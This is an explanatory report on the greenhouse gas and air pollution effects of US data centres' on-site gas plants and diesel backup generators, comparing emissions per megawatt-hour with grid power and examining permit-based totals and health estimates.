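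xAI is also building a permanent plant on the same site. In March 2026 Mississippi approved 41 turbines for it, totalling 1.2 GW, and opponents appealed the permit. xAI expects to finish the plant in early 2027, according to court documents cited in Our Tupelo's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit*. Turbines that started running in August 2025 would use up their permit-free year months before then. Musk has also ordered five much larger turbines, totalling 1.9 GW. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, agreed in April 2026 to buy about $2 billion of mobile turbines and related equipment.

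### Vantage in Virginia

Vantage Data Centers did the same at a smaller scale. Its VA2 data centre is in Sterling, Virginia, in the same county as Data Center Alley. The local utility told the company that it could not connect the site for many years. Since September 2025, the data centre has run on eight trailer-mounted turbines, which operate around the clock beside a residential neighbourhood. Residents compare the noise to jet engines.

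The eight turbines can produce 132 MW, and the computing equipment can use 96 MW, according to Cleanview's *Vantage VA2*. If cooling and other overhead add a fifth to the computing load, the site needs about 115 MW at full power. Seven turbines could just about supply that, leaving one spare. Unlike the mobile turbines in Southaven, those at Sterling have an air permit, which also covers 51 backup diesel generators, according to *New Study Highlights Public Health Impacts of Gas Turbine-Powered Data Centers* by PEC, a Virginia conservation group that opposes such plants. Vantage plans to connect the site to the grid eventually.

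### Why announced projects stall

On-site plants need a lot of money early, and many developers can't raise it. Lenders want a long-term contract with a reliable customer. Customers want a believable schedule before they sign, and a developer can't offer one until it has paid deposits on scarce equipment. xAI avoided this problem by building a plant for its own use.

Fermi America plans a 17 GW complex near Amarillo, Texas, called Project Matador, and raised $746 million by selling shares to the public. Energy Central reported that the company had no tenant, buildings or chief executive in April 2026. The company's website described the project as under construction, but Cleanview's satellite images showed no noticeable activity for months. Project Matador nevertheless ranks third by potential emissions on the list of plants that Bird and colleagues compiled.

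Project Jupiter in New Mexico has a customer but no permit or gas. Oracle and OpenAI planned a 2.45 GW plant there as part of Stargate, OpenAI's programme of giant data centres. Under federal rules, a gas plant that could emit more than 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides usually faces a full review, which can add years. The developer split the site into two plants and asked for a limit just under 250 tons on each. One of them could have emitted 521 tons without the limit. State regulators said limits so close to the threshold were not enforceable in practice, and the developer lowered both to 245. After more than 7,000 public comments, it withdrew the applications in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons a year in all. The state's Supreme Court suspended the new permit proceedings in August and refused in September to let them resume.

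Fuel cells also need gas, but New Mexico blocked the planned pipeline to the site, according to Cleanview. The pipeline company had promised to start deliveries on 15 August 2026, but that date passed without an approved route. The company now aims for February 2027. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027 and full power in mid-2028.

A similar permit problem in New Jersey led Nebius, which is building a data centre for Microsoft, to replace a planned gas plant with 328 MW of fuel cells.

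A permit is weak evidence that a plant will be built at its announced size. The Nexus data centre campus in Hubbard, Texas, has applied to run 5,230 MW of generators but has contracted for only enough gas to supply about 750 MW. It may sign more contracts later, or it may have asked for a large permit to keep its options open. Bird and colleagues count all the generators in the application.

### Are the plants temporary?

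Many developers describe on-site gas as "bridge" power, which will supply the data centre until the grid connection arrives. The plant's total emissions depend heavily on how much it runs after that. A plant that supplies 100 MW around the clock generates about 2.6 TWh over three years and about 22 TWh over 25 years. If the plant becomes a backup, it generates almost nothing after the bridge period.

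Colossus 1 is the best test so far of what happens to on-site turbines once grid power arrives. It began receiving 150 MW from the grid in May 2025, and the Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025) announced that the turbines that had powered its first phase would be removed. A year later, satellite images showed 12 turbines still there, down from 35, and the grid supply had probably grown to 300 MW. Holbrook and colleagues treat the site as an example of bridge power that turns into backup, but Cleanview counts the remaining 198 MW of turbines as part of the site's regular power supply. Nobody has published how many hours these turbines run.

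Removing a turbine from one site may not stop its emissions. Turbines are scarce, and buyers have paid a premium for early delivery slots, so a turbine that leaves one data centre is likely to be used at another. xAI reduced its turbine fleet in Memphis while expanding its fleet in Southaven.

Other projects, such as the 41 turbines for Southaven, look permanent from the start. Some developers want a grid connection mainly as a backup for their own plant, and power companies increasingly supply on-site electricity under long-term contracts. Liberty Energy plans a 2 GW campus in West Texas that would start on its own gas and could connect to the grid in 2028, but most of the site would still depend on its own plant. The machines can also run for more than a decade, since Caterpillar schedules a major overhaul of its engines after 80,000 hours, or about ten years of nearly constant use, and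 they can keep running afterwards.

Once a company has paid for a plant, it has less reason to switch to the grid, because it compares only the cost of fuel and maintenance with the price of grid power. Slow grid connections also keep "temporary" plants running for longer. A site that waits seven years for a connection will burn gas until the early 2030s, even if it then switches to the grid.

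## How much more does on-site gas power emit than grid power?

The power that data centres generate on site with gas engines and small turbines causes 63 to 80% more greenhouse gas emissions per unit of electricity than average American grid power, according to the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather (2026) in *Off-grid data centers have 60-80% higher emissions*. These machines burn a lot of gas per unit of electricity. Methane, the main ingredient of natural gas, also leaks on its way to the site, and some passes through the engines unburned. The size of the gap depends on the kind of grid power used for comparison.

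### Carbon dioxide from burning the gas

A generator's heat rate is the fuel energy it burns for each unit of electricity, so a lower heat rate means higher efficiency. American engineers state it in British thermal units (Btu) per kilowatt-hour. One kilowatt-hour is 3,412 Btu, so a perfect generator would have a heat rate of 3,412. The US Energy Information Administration's *Average Tested Heat Rates by Prime Mover and Energy Source* gives 2024 averages for gas-fired plants of 10,999 for simple-cycle turbines, 8,924 for piston engines and 7,548 for combined-cycle plants. At those rates, they turn 31%, 38% and 45% of the fuel's energy into electricity, respectively.

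Burning a million Btu of gas releases 52.91 kg of carbon dioxide, according to EIA's *Carbon Dioxide Emissions Coefficients* (2024). The rest is multiplication:

carbon dioxide per MWh = million Btu burned per MWh × 52.91 kg

An average piston engine burns 8.924 million Btu of gas to make one megawatt-hour of electricity, so it emits 472 kg of carbon dioxide. The same calculation gives 582 kg for a simple-cycle turbine and 399 kg for a combined-cycle plant. The EIA table does not cover fuel cells, but Hausfather's result for them implies a heat rate of about 6.9 million Btu per megawatt-hour, and so emissions of about 365 kg.

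Utilities have long used simple-cycle turbines and piston engines, mostly when demand peaks. According to EIA, the turbines produced about 13% of their maximum possible output in 2022, and the engines 18%. Their inefficiency wastes little fuel when they run so rarely. The economist Meredith Fowlie points out in *Buying Time, Burning Gas* (2026) that the same kinds of machines burn gas every hour of the year at an off-grid data centre, whereas a data centre on the grid can draw on a cleaner mix of power.

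### Methane from the wells and the engines

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, estimates that a kilogram of methane from fossil fuels causes about 30 times as much warming over 100 years as a kilogram of carbon dioxide, so small leaks matter.

Some methane escapes from wells, processing plants and pipelines. Hausfather uses a national average leakage rate of 2.3% of production, from a 2018 study by Alvarez and colleagues. For every million Btu of gas delivered, which contains about 18.6 kg of methane, another 0.44 kg escapes and warms the planet as much as 13.2 kg of carbon dioxide. A less efficient generator needs more gas, so it also causes more leakage.

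More methane escapes at the data centre, where some of it passes through an engine unburned. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes default values for this "slip" in its reporting rules. *Table W-7 to Subpart W of Part 98* (2024) gives 0.522 kg of methane per million Btu for a four-stroke lean-burn engine, or about 2.8% of the methane that goes in. For a gas turbine it gives 0.004 kg, or about 0.02%.

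Adding the three sources gives these totals, in kilograms of CO2e per megawatt-hour:

| Generator | Burning gas | Upstream leaks | Slip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple-cycle turbine | 582 | 145 | 1 | 728 |
| Piston engine (lean-burn) | 472 | 118 | 140 | 730 |
| Combined-cycle plant | 399 | 100 | 1 | 500 |
| Fuel cell | about 365 | about 91 | close to 0 | about 456 |

The piston engine burns almost a fifth less gas than the turbine, but methane slip cancels the whole advantage. Hausfather's totals are close to these, at 705 kg for the turbine and 740 kg for the engine. They differ slightly because Hausfather took heat rates from manufacturers' data sheets for the models developers are buying. Those sheets describe machines in good condition, while the EIA averages include old ones.

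Methane slip depends heavily on the type of engine. EPA (2024) sorts gas engines into two-stroke lean-burn, four-stroke lean-burn and four-stroke rich-burn designs. Lean-burn engines mix the gas with much more air than it needs to burn. This keeps the flame cool and limits nitrogen oxides, but it leaves pockets of the thin mixture unburned. The EPA default for a rich-burn engine is 0.045 kg of methane per million Btu, less than a tenth of the lean-burn value. At the same heat rate, a rich-burn engine would emit about 600 kg of CO2e per MWh in total.

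Many of the large engines that developers buy for continuous power are lean-burn. If the engines at OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, supplied its full 1.4 GW all year at Hausfather's 740 kg per MWh, they would cause about 9 million tonnes of CO2e, including about 1.7 million tonnes from methane slip. But a default value is a rough guide to any particular engine, and slip usually rises when an engine runs well below full power.

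Upstream leakage is also uncertain and varies between gas fields. Each extra percentage point of leakage adds about 60 kg per MWh for a simple-cycle turbine, 50 for a piston engine and 40 for a combined-cycle plant.

### The comparison with average grid power

Hausfather used the EPA's 2023 average emission rates for ERCOT, the grid that serves most of Texas, for PJM, the largest US grid, and for the whole country. The grid figures also include leaks of the gas supplied to power plants, methane from coal mines and 3% for transmission losses. The percentages imply that grid power causes about 411 to 433 kg of CO2e per MWh on this basis.

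Engines and turbines emit 31 to 63% more carbon dioxide per MWh than the grid. Methane widens the gap by 70 to 190 kg per MWh, with engines at the high end.

A data centre that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 million MWh. Simple-cycle turbines, at 705 kg of CO2e per MWh, would emit about 6.2 million tonnes to supply it. Average grid power, at about 420 kg per MWh, would emit about 3.7 million tonnes. Using on-site turbines would therefore add about 2.5 million tonnes a year.

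Fuel cells and on-site combined-cycle plants emit only 7 to 10% more per MWh than the US grid average, so developers' choice of equipment matters as much as their decision to leave the grid. Hausfather uses Cleanview's tracker to estimate that simple-cycle turbines make up about 46% of off-grid capacity, piston engines 34%, fuel cells 14% and combined-cycle plants almost zero, with the rest unattributed. Weighting emissions by those shares gives an average of about 680 kg per MWh.

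However, only about 30% of the planned capacity in the tracker has identified equipment. In a separate count, Bird and colleagues found at least 16 plants whose developers say they will use combined-cycle equipment. Those plants account for 40.9 GW, or 29%, of the 143 GW on the researchers' list. Some of the developers may fail to get the large turbines and buy smaller ones instead. If they get the large turbines, the average plant will be much cleaner than the ones running now.

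### Seven regions and the Cheyenne exception

Off-grid projects cluster in a few regions, which differ in how much their grids emit and how much of their gas leaks. Hausfather therefore repeated the comparison for seven data centre hotspots, using each local grid's average emissions in 2025, including those from imported power. He took each region's leakage rate from aircraft and satellite surveys of the gas field most likely to supply it, and applied the same rate to the gas burned by the grid's power plants. Engines and simple-cycle turbines emitted 36 to 95% more than the local grid in six of the seven regions.

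The exception was Cheyenne, Wyoming, where on-site gas emits no more per megawatt-hour than the grid does on average. Coal still generates nearly 60% of the grid's power there and releases about 96 kg of carbon dioxide per million Btu, almost twice as much as gas, so the grid's average is as high as that of an inefficient gas turbine.

That result depends on where one draws the boundary of the grid. EPA's *eGRID Summary Tables 2023* (2025) lists an average of 473 kg per MWh for its Rockies region, which includes Colorado, and 832 kg for power plants in Wyoming alone. These figures count only emissions from the power plants themselves. Counted the same way, a simple-cycle turbine emits about 583 kg per MWh, 23% more than the Rockies average and 30% less than Wyoming's.

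Hausfather found that even in Cheyenne, engines and turbines emit 55 to 64% more than a new combined-cycle plant on the grid would. Some developers in Wyoming have chosen cleaner equipment. Google will use 900 MW of fuel cells there, alongside more than 1 GW of large Mitsubishi turbines, according to SemiAnalysis, which published the study by Holbrook and colleagues. The fuel cells should emit about a third less than the simple-cycle turbines.

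Connecting to Cheyenne's grid could also raise emissions by more than the grid's average rate indicates. Hausfather notes that utilities can delay closing coal plants to serve large new loads, and those plants emit far more per megawatt-hour than any of the on-site options.

### Is average grid power the right yardstick?

What a developer's choice does to the climate depends on which plants would have supplied the data centre if it had joined the grid.

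If the utility would otherwise have built a new combined-cycle plant, the gap is a little smaller than with average grid power. By Hausfather's values, such a plant causes about 455 kg of CO2e per MWh, and a simple-cycle turbine emits 55% more and a piston engine about 63% more. With EIA's heat rates, the gap narrows to 46%, because the national combined-cycle fleet includes old plants.

If existing plants would have run harder instead, the EPA's "non-baseload" rate is a rough proxy for the emissions of that marginal power. It covers plants that raise and lower their output with demand. In 2023 it was 635 kg per MWh for the United States and 576 for ERCOT. EPA's *eGRID2012 Version 1.0 Year 2009 GHG Annual Output Emission Rates* recommends average rates for a carbon footprint and allows non-baseload rates for estimating the emissions avoided by using less electricity. The same reasoning applies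 to the emissions added by using more.

These rates leave out upstream methane, so the fair comparison is with the on-site machines' direct emissions, which are 583 kg for the turbine and 612 kg for the engine, including methane slip. Grid plants also have to generate about 4% more electricity than the data centre uses, to cover line losses.

| Grid power replaced | kg CO2e per MWh | Simple-cycle turbine | Piston engine |
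|---|---|---|---|
| Average grid, upstream methane included | 411 to 433 | 63 to 72% more | 71 to 80% more |
| New combined-cycle plant, upstream methane included | about 455 | 55% more | 63% more |
| Non-baseload plants in ERCOT, upstream methane left out | 601 | 3% less | 2% more |
| Non-baseload plants in the US, upstream methane left out | 663 | 12% less | 8% less |

On-site gas power therefore emits only slightly more than the existing plants that would otherwise supply the power. Counting methane leaks from the fuel supply would probably widen the gap somewhat, because coal supplies part of the grid's extra power and coal mines leak less methane per megawatt-hour than the gas supply does. The gap also varies by region. With line losses, the non-baseload rate is about 432 kg per MWh in upstate New York and 902 in the northern part of the grid that runs through Kansas, so a simple-cycle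 turbine would emit 35% more than the extra grid power in New York and 35% less in Kansas. WattTime, a nonprofit that publishes marginal emissions data, uses these regional differences to compare sites for data centres, and says developers should also consider where new clean power would displace the most fossil fuel.

The non-baseload comparison fits the first year or two of a large load. Over the data centre's life, it is better to compare on-site turbines with the grid plants that companies would otherwise build to serve it. The turbines emit about 50% more than combined-cycle plants would, and almost all of their emissions are extra if the alternative is wind and solar farms with storage.

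The gap between on-site gas and average grid power should also widen over time. Hausfather points out that a gas plant on the grid can cut its output when wind and solar power are cheap, but an off-grid plant cannot unless its owner adds renewables or connects it to the grid later. If average grid emissions fell from 420 to 280 kg per MWh, a turbine that still emitted 705 kg per MWh would go from 68% above the average to about 150% above it.

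A developer who cannot get a grid connection before 2031 may have to choose between on-site gas and waiting. In that case, the full 6.2 million tonnes a year from a 1 GW site counts as extra emissions until the connection would have arrived, unless the customer would have rented computing elsewhere in the meantime.

### Counting methane over 20 years

Methane breaks down in the air within a decade or so, while much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries. Its multiplier therefore depends on the period: about 30 over 100 years and about 83 over 20. The derivation above changes as follows:

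| Generator | Methane over 100 years | Methane over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Simple-cycle turbine | 728 | 987 |
| Piston engine (lean-burn) | 730 | 1,185 |
| Combined-cycle plant | 500 | 678 |
| Fuel cell | about 456 | about 617 |

On the 20-year count, the grid's figure also rises, to roughly 545 kg per MWh, because some grid plants also burn gas. A simple-cycle turbine then emits about 80% more than average grid power, and a lean-burn engine emits more than twice as much. Governments and companies mostly set their targets with the 100-year figure, but the 20-year figure is a better guide to warming in the next few decades, when many of these plants will run.

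Methane has drawn new attention to on-site gas, including in the podcast episode *Data centers' looming methane surge* (Kann, 2026). The guest, Olya Irzak, runs Frost Methane, a company that works on methane leaks. Irzak estimates that 50 GW of new on-site gas could emit 380 million tonnes of CO2e over 18 months, according to Hausfather.

That total is alarming, but the emissions rate it implies is moderate. If 50 GW ran at full capacity for 18 months, it would generate 657 million MWh, so 380 million tonnes works out at 0.58 tonnes per MWh, less than Hausfather's figure for either engines or turbines. If the plants ran at 60% of capacity, the same total would need 0.96 tonnes per MWh, close to the 20-year figure for a simple-cycle turbine. The estimate is plausible in either case, but the 50 GW is its weak point, since only about 3 GW should be running by the end of 2026.

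### How to read the headline totals

Two estimates of what all the announced plants could emit have appeared widely in the news. Bird and colleagues give 662 million short tons of greenhouse gas a year, more than Australia emits. Day and Chediak give 318 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, which would raise emissions from the US power sector by about 20%. One figure looks like double the other, but they rest on nearly the same emissions per unit of electricity:

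| | Bird and colleagues | Day and Chediak |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 143 GW | 126 GW |
| Share of the year at full power | 100% | 60% |
| Electricity a year | 1,253 TWh | 662 TWh |
| Emissions a year | 601 million tonnes | 318 million tonnes |
| Emissions per MWh | 0.48 tonnes | 0.48 tonnes |

At 60% running time, the plants on Bird's list would emit about 360 million tonnes. The rest of the difference comes from the number of plants on each list. Day and Chediak also calculated that their 99 plants would raise power-sector emissions by as much as a third if they ran at full capacity all the time.

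Bird and colleagues used permit documents where they could. A US air permit states a plant's potential to emit, which is the pollution it would cause if it ran at the maximum the permit allows with the required controls in place. Regulators use this upper limit to decide which rules apply, and actual emissions can be lower. Of the 662 million short tons, 386 million (58%) come from projects that had not applied for a permit by 30 April 2026. For those, the researchers assumed the plants would run all 8,760 hours of the year and use simple-cycle turbines unless the developer had announced something else. Plants with a final permit account for 134 million short tons, about 121 million tonnes.

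A permit's emissions total is not always based on full-time running. The PowerConneX I and II plants in New Albany, Ohio, would have 336 MW of capacity and emit up to 515,358 short tons a year. If they ran at full power all year, that would be about 0.16 tonnes per MWh, which is lower than any gas plant can achieve. Either the permit limits their hours, or some of the generators are spares.

Data centres use power more steadily than most customers, so their plants might come closer to the permit figure than an ordinary power station. EIA's *Natural gas combined-cycle power plants increased utilization with improved technology* (2023) reports that the average American combined-cycle plant produced 57% of its maximum in 2022, about the level Day and Chediak assume in their lower case. But off-grid sites have spare generators, so their plants produce only 59 to 77% of their maximum even when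 the data centre is at full load. If the data centre averages 80 to 90% of full load, that falls to between 47 and 69%.

Some early sites have run without that margin. Bird and colleagues cite thermal images of xAI's first Memphis site that showed at least 33 of its 35 turbines running at once.

xAI's permanent plant in Southaven shows how to apply this. Bird and colleagues list it at 1,240 MW and 6.4 million short tons a year, or 5.8 million tonnes. If the turbines generate 59 to 77% of their maximum, they will emit 3.4 to 4.5 million tonnes. Upstream leaks at the national rate would add about a quarter.

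The published permit totals overlap, so adding them together would count some plants twice. SEJ's *Gas-Fired Data Centers Could Emit More Greenhouse Gases Than Entire Nations* reports that WIRED reviewed permits for gas projects at 11 campuses linked to OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and xAI and found potential emissions of more than 129 million tons a year. Many of the same plants are on Bird's list. A permit can also cover more than the gas plant. The Texas Tribune found that the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, may emit more than 1.6 million tons a year from 10 gas turbines and 62 backup diesel generators, although the diesels should run for only a few hours a year.

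### Is 0.48 tonnes per MWh too low?

The 0.48-tonne figure is lower than this section's derivation implies, even before counting upstream methane. Day and Chediak say they used the gas consumption of a typical single-cycle generator, but their figure corresponds to a heat rate of about 9,070 Btu per kWh. That is close to EIA's average for piston engines, while its average for simple-cycle turbines gives 0.58 tonnes.

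Bird's average is lower than the simple-cycle value partly because some of the plants would use combined-cycle equipment. Their method also assumes that piston engines emit 0.49 short tons (444 kg) per MWh, but an average engine emits more than that in carbon dioxide alone, before counting methane slip. With slip, engines emit about 612 kg per MWh on site, 38% more than Bird and colleagues assumed. Their assumption about undecided plants could instead overstate emissions, because a combined-cycle plant emits about a third less than simple-cycle turbines.

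Bird and colleagues also left out leaks from the gas fields and pipelines that would supply the plants. A leakage rate of 2.3% would raise emissions from 0.48 to about 0.60 tonnes of CO2e per MWh, and the total from 601 million to about 750 million tonnes.

### What the running plants emit

Most of the plants counted in the two totals do not exist. Multiplying 0.48 tonnes by the capacity that is running, or soon could be, gives much smaller numbers. The results below are simple calculations, not published estimates, and assume the plants run full-time. They compare the plants' emissions with the 1,485 million tonnes of carbon dioxide that the US power sector emitted in 2025, according to Day and Chediak.

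| On-site gas capacity | Emissions a year | Share of US power-sector emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 GW, running in mid-2026 | 8 million tonnes | 0.6% |
| 3 GW, expected by the end of 2026 | 13 million tonnes | 0.8% |
| 5 GW, low case for the end of 2027 | 21 million tonnes | 1.4% |
| 13 GW, high case for the end of 2027 | 55 million tonnes | 3.7% |
| 126 GW, everything on BloombergNEF's list | 530 million tonnes | 36% |

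Cleanview's 2 GW is generator output, so any spare machines would lower these figures. Counting methane would raise them. At the average of 680 kg per MWh for the equipment developers have chosen so far, 13 GW would emit about 77 million tonnes of CO2e a year. The same data centres would cause about 48 million tonnes on average grid power, so going off-grid would add about 30 million tonnes.

On the same assumptions, the 15 to 27 GW the IEA expects in 2030 would emit 63 to 114 million tonnes a year, or 4 to 8% of the US power sector's current emissions.

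## How much do diesel backup generators emit, and could they run more often?

Data centres' diesel backup generators run so rarely that they add little to a site's yearly carbon dioxide emissions. They have a larger effect on local air quality, because most have weak pollution controls and many are close to homes. In 2026 the US government began letting grid operators call on them during power shortages, so they may run for more hours.

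### How many generators are there?

American data centres had about 55 GW of diesel generators in 2024, up from 20 GW in 2018, according to *Diesel Generators at Data Centers*, a report by Better Data Center Project, a policy group that wants to limit the industry's environmental harm. The group estimates that the data centres used about 200 TWh of electricity in 2024, an average of 23 GW, so the generators could supply more than twice their average demand. Operators buy spares in case an engine fails to start, and they buy enough for a building's full load before the servers fill it.

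Virginia has the largest fleet, with 10,500 generators totalling 27 GW permitted at data centres by the end of 2025. The number is rising fast. JLARC, the state legislature's audit commission, counted about 8,000 in *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), and PEC gives more than 13,000. Some of these generators are not yet on site. The permitted capacity is more than twice the data centre load on the whole of PJM, the grid that includes Virginia. David Souder, who runs system operations at PJM, puts that load at about 11 GW in *Providing Reliable Electricity in a New Reality* (2026).

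The average Virginia data centre site has permits for 54 generators of one to three megawatts each. A site can store enough diesel to run them for up to 96 hours, Latitude Media reports.

Backup generators are switched off for most of the year. Operators told JLARC that they run each one for 10 to 30 minutes a month and for one to four hours in an annual test, which adds up to between 3 and 10 hours a year. Most also reported no more than two outages per site in two years, nearly all lasting one to five hours. The companies reported these figures themselves, but *Intro to Data Centers and Air Quality* (Barnes, 2025), a slide deck for Pennsylvania regulators by a consultant who obtains air permits for data centres, gives a similar figure of about 10 hours of testing a year per generator.

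Some data centres run their backup generators for longer. A dip in grid voltage that lasts seconds can make a data centre switch to its generators and stay on them for hours, according to Latitude Media. Nobody publishes how often this happens.

### How much carbon dioxide do they emit?

Burning diesel releases about 74 kg of carbon dioxide per million Btu, 40% more than gas. A generator that turns 32% of the fuel's energy into electricity therefore emits about 0.79 kg per kilowatt-hour. Large engines near full load can emit less, around 0.7 kg, but Latitude Media puts even modern generators at up to 0.9 kg.

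At 0.79 kg per kWh, diesel power emits about twice as much as average American grid power and a third more than a simple-cycle gas turbine, not counting methane leaks from the gas supply. The table uses this figure for the 100 MW example site, whose grid power causes about 350,000 tonnes of emissions a year at 400 kg per MWh.

| Hours on diesel at full load | Electricity | Carbon dioxide | Compared with a year of grid power |
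|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 MWh | 790 tonnes | 0.2% |
| 50 | 5,000 MWh | 3,950 tonnes | 1.1% |
| 500 | 50,000 MWh | 39,500 tonnes | 11% |
| 8,760 (all year) | 876,000 MWh | 692,000 tonnes | 198% |

A simple-cycle gas plant that powered the same site would emit 790 tonnes in about 14 hours.

Some of the diesel emissions are offset because the site stops using grid power while its engines run. If the grid emits 400 kg per MWh, 50 hours on diesel avoid 2,000 tonnes of grid emissions, leaving a net addition of about 1,950 tonnes. Operators mostly call on backup engines when demand peaks, and the engines then often replace inefficient gas turbines. In those cases, the net addition is about 1,000 tonnes.

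If the whole American fleet of 55 GW ran at full output for 10 hours a year, it would emit about 430,000 tonnes, or 0.6% of the roughly 68 million tonnes from American data centres' electricity use in 2024. Tests often run at part load, so the real figure is probably lower. Running at full output for 50 hours a year would emit about 2.2 million tonnes.

### Why the engine's tier matters

The main pollutants from diesel engines are nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide and fine particles, including soot. Nitrogen oxides irritate the lungs and help form ozone, the harmful part of smog. The EPA sorts diesel engines into tiers by how much of these pollutants they may emit. Data centres use Tier 2 engines, which can meet their older standard through engine design alone, and Tier 4 engines, which need equipment that cleans the exhaust.

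Many newer data centres buy a Tier 2 engine and add a catalyst and a soot filter, an arrangement that Barnes calls "Tier 4 compliant". The engine may then be as clean as a Tier 4 model, but it is still legally an emergency generator.

| | Tier 2 | Tier 4 compliant | Tier 4 certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution control | Engine design only | Tier 2 engine with added catalyst and filter | Maker certifies the engine to Tier 4 |
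| Federal limit on nitrogen oxides, grams per kWh | 6.4, including unburned hydrocarbons | Same certificate as Tier 2; the site's permit may be stricter | 0.67 |
| Federal limit on particles, grams per kWh | 0.20 | Same certificate as Tier 2; the site's permit may be stricter | 0.03 |
| Legal use | Emergencies, plus limited hours for tests and other purposes | Emergencies, plus limited hours for tests and other purposes | Any, within the site's permit |

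These limits explain why air regulators worry about backup engines even though the engines add little carbon dioxide. If the 100 MW site runs Tier 2 engines at their emission limit for 50 hours, it emits 32 tonnes of nitrogen oxides. American power plants emit about 0.2 kg of nitrogen oxides per MWh on average, so a year of grid power for the site causes about 175 tonnes. Fifty hours on diesel therefore emit about 18% as much nitrogen oxides as a year of grid power, but only about 1% as much carbon dioxide. The engines also release the nitrogen oxides beside the data centre, often close to homes.

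Tier 4 engines would cut the 32 tonnes to about 3. However, exhaust catalysts work only once they are hot, so they do little during a 20-minute monthly test. JLARC cites reductions of up to 90% "over long run times".

More than 70% of the diesel capacity in Virginia is Tier 2, though over half of the newly permitted capacity meets Tier 4 standards, according to Latitude Media. Tier 4 engines cost more and are harder to get. A certified Tier 4 generator must also shut down if its emissions controls fail, according to the engine maker Cummins, and data centre operators do not want a faulty catalyst to stop their backup power during an emergency.

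### What have researchers measured in Virginia?

The most detailed study of local pollution is *Localized Air Pollution Impacts from Data Centers in Northern Virginia* (2026), by Pitt, Suen and Plisko of Virginia Commonwealth University. They mapped emissions from 138 data centres in the region, using state records of each site's permitted and actual emissions between 2015 and 2023. They conclude that a single data centre's emissions are minor but the whole cluster's are significant. In some neighbourhoods, exposure to data centre pollution already matches or exceeds exposure to pollution from the region's Possum Point power station.

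According to VCU's press release, data centres' emissions of nitrogen oxides rose by 111% over the eight years, but sites still emitted only about 4 to 7% of what their permits allowed. These emissions made up 11% of the nitrogen oxides from the region's point sources, meaning power plants, factories and other fixed sites. The release uses the term "nitrous oxide", but this must be an error for nitrogen oxides, because diesel engines emit only traces of nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas.

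JLARC reached a less worrying conclusion from similar data. It found that data centres produced less than 4% of Northern Virginia's nitrogen oxides and 0.1% or less of its carbon monoxide and particles. The two nitrogen oxide shares are compatible because JLARC also counted cars and lorries, which emit far more than all the region's fixed sites. JLARC notes that the region's air improved overall as the industry grew, because emissions from cars and other sources fell by more than data centre emissions rose.

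The two studies also agree on the worst case. JLARC estimates that if every data centre in the region emitted its full allowance, the total would exceed 9,000 tons of nitrogen oxides, about half of what all sources in the region normally emit in a year. Added to those normal emissions, this would make up about a third of the new total, matching the 33% that Pitt and colleagues calculated.

Actual emissions are far below permitted levels largely because regulators plan for long outages. EPA suggests that regulators assume 500 hours of operation a year by default when calculating how much an emergency generator could emit, according to its *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers*. An engine that runs for 10 to 35 hours a year uses 2 to 7% of that. The press release's statement that most data centres run their generators "about 5% of the time" seems inconsistent with this, since 5% of a year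 is about 440 hours. The intended figure may have been 5% of permitted emissions.

Regional averages can hide problems near individual sites. Some of the 138 data centres already emit 30% or more of their allowance. Pitt and colleagues also found higher exposure in areas with lower incomes and less education, but no link with race.

Campaigners blame the way Virginia issues permits. A site that could emit 100 tons or more of nitrogen oxides a year faces a stricter review, so developers accept limits that keep emissions just below that level. At the Tier 2 limit, the 100 MW site would reach 100 tons after about 142 hours, or six days, at full load. According to Sierra Club's *Amazon's Secret Coal Plant in Northern Virginia* (2026), the state has issued more than 180 of these "minor source" permits for data centres since 2000 and does not have to consider their combined effect. Around Sterling,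 three dozen sites may together emit more than 3,000 tons.

The Sierra Club's comparison with a coal plant uses permitted emissions, which are at least 14 times what sites actually emit at the rates measured so far. The objection to reviewing each site separately is stronger, because an outage that hits one site in a cluster can hit them all. JLARC acknowledges that little is known about the effects close to the engines. Regional monitors miss them, and existing models work poorly for engines that run for a few minutes at a time. Virginia's Department of Environmental Quality has started measuring the air around data centres in Loudoun and Prince William counties through its *Data Center Air Monitoring Project*.

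### What do the health estimates rest on?

Han, Wu and colleagues at the University of California, Riverside and Caltech estimated the health effects of this pollution in *The Unpaid Toll* (2024). They assumed that Virginia's backup generators emit 10% of what their permits allow, then used COBRA, an EPA screening model, to model the resulting changes in each county's air quality, illness, deaths and health costs. They estimated about 14,000 extra cases of asthma symptoms a year and a health cost of $220 million to $300 million, some of it in states far downwind.

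The 10% assumption looks high next to the 4 to 7% that Pitt and colleagues report. If health costs fall in proportion to emissions, the range becomes roughly $90 million to $210 million. COBRA counts each episode of symptoms as a "case", so one person with asthma can account for several. The model also uses yearly totals, but generators emit in short bursts whose effect depends on the wind and temperature that day. However, Virginia has permitted thousands more generators since 2023, so the same share of permitted emissions would now cause more harm.

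Han and colleagues estimate that all US data centres will cause health costs of more than $20 billion a year by the end of the decade, mostly from the power plants that supply them and very little from backup engines.

The industry responds that the engines hardly run. In Axios' *New reports raise pollution questions about Virginia data centers* (2026), Nicole Riley of the Data Center Coalition, which represents the large operators, pointed to JLARC's finding of a "relatively small contributor to regional air pollution". That fairly describes the past decade, but it would not hold if the engines began to run for hundreds of hours a year.

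### How long may a generator run?

Federal rules set no limit on the hours an emergency generator may run during emergencies such as power cuts. They allow up to 100 hours a year for maintenance and testing. Operators may use up to 50 of those hours for other purposes, but generally not to earn money by relieving strain on the grid.

Grid operators and utilities would like to use backup generators for "demand response", which means paying customers to take less power from the grid when supplies are short. A data centre can do that without switching anything off by running on its diesel generators. In 2013 the EPA allowed emergency engines to run for up to 100 hours a year for emergency demand response, but a federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2015.

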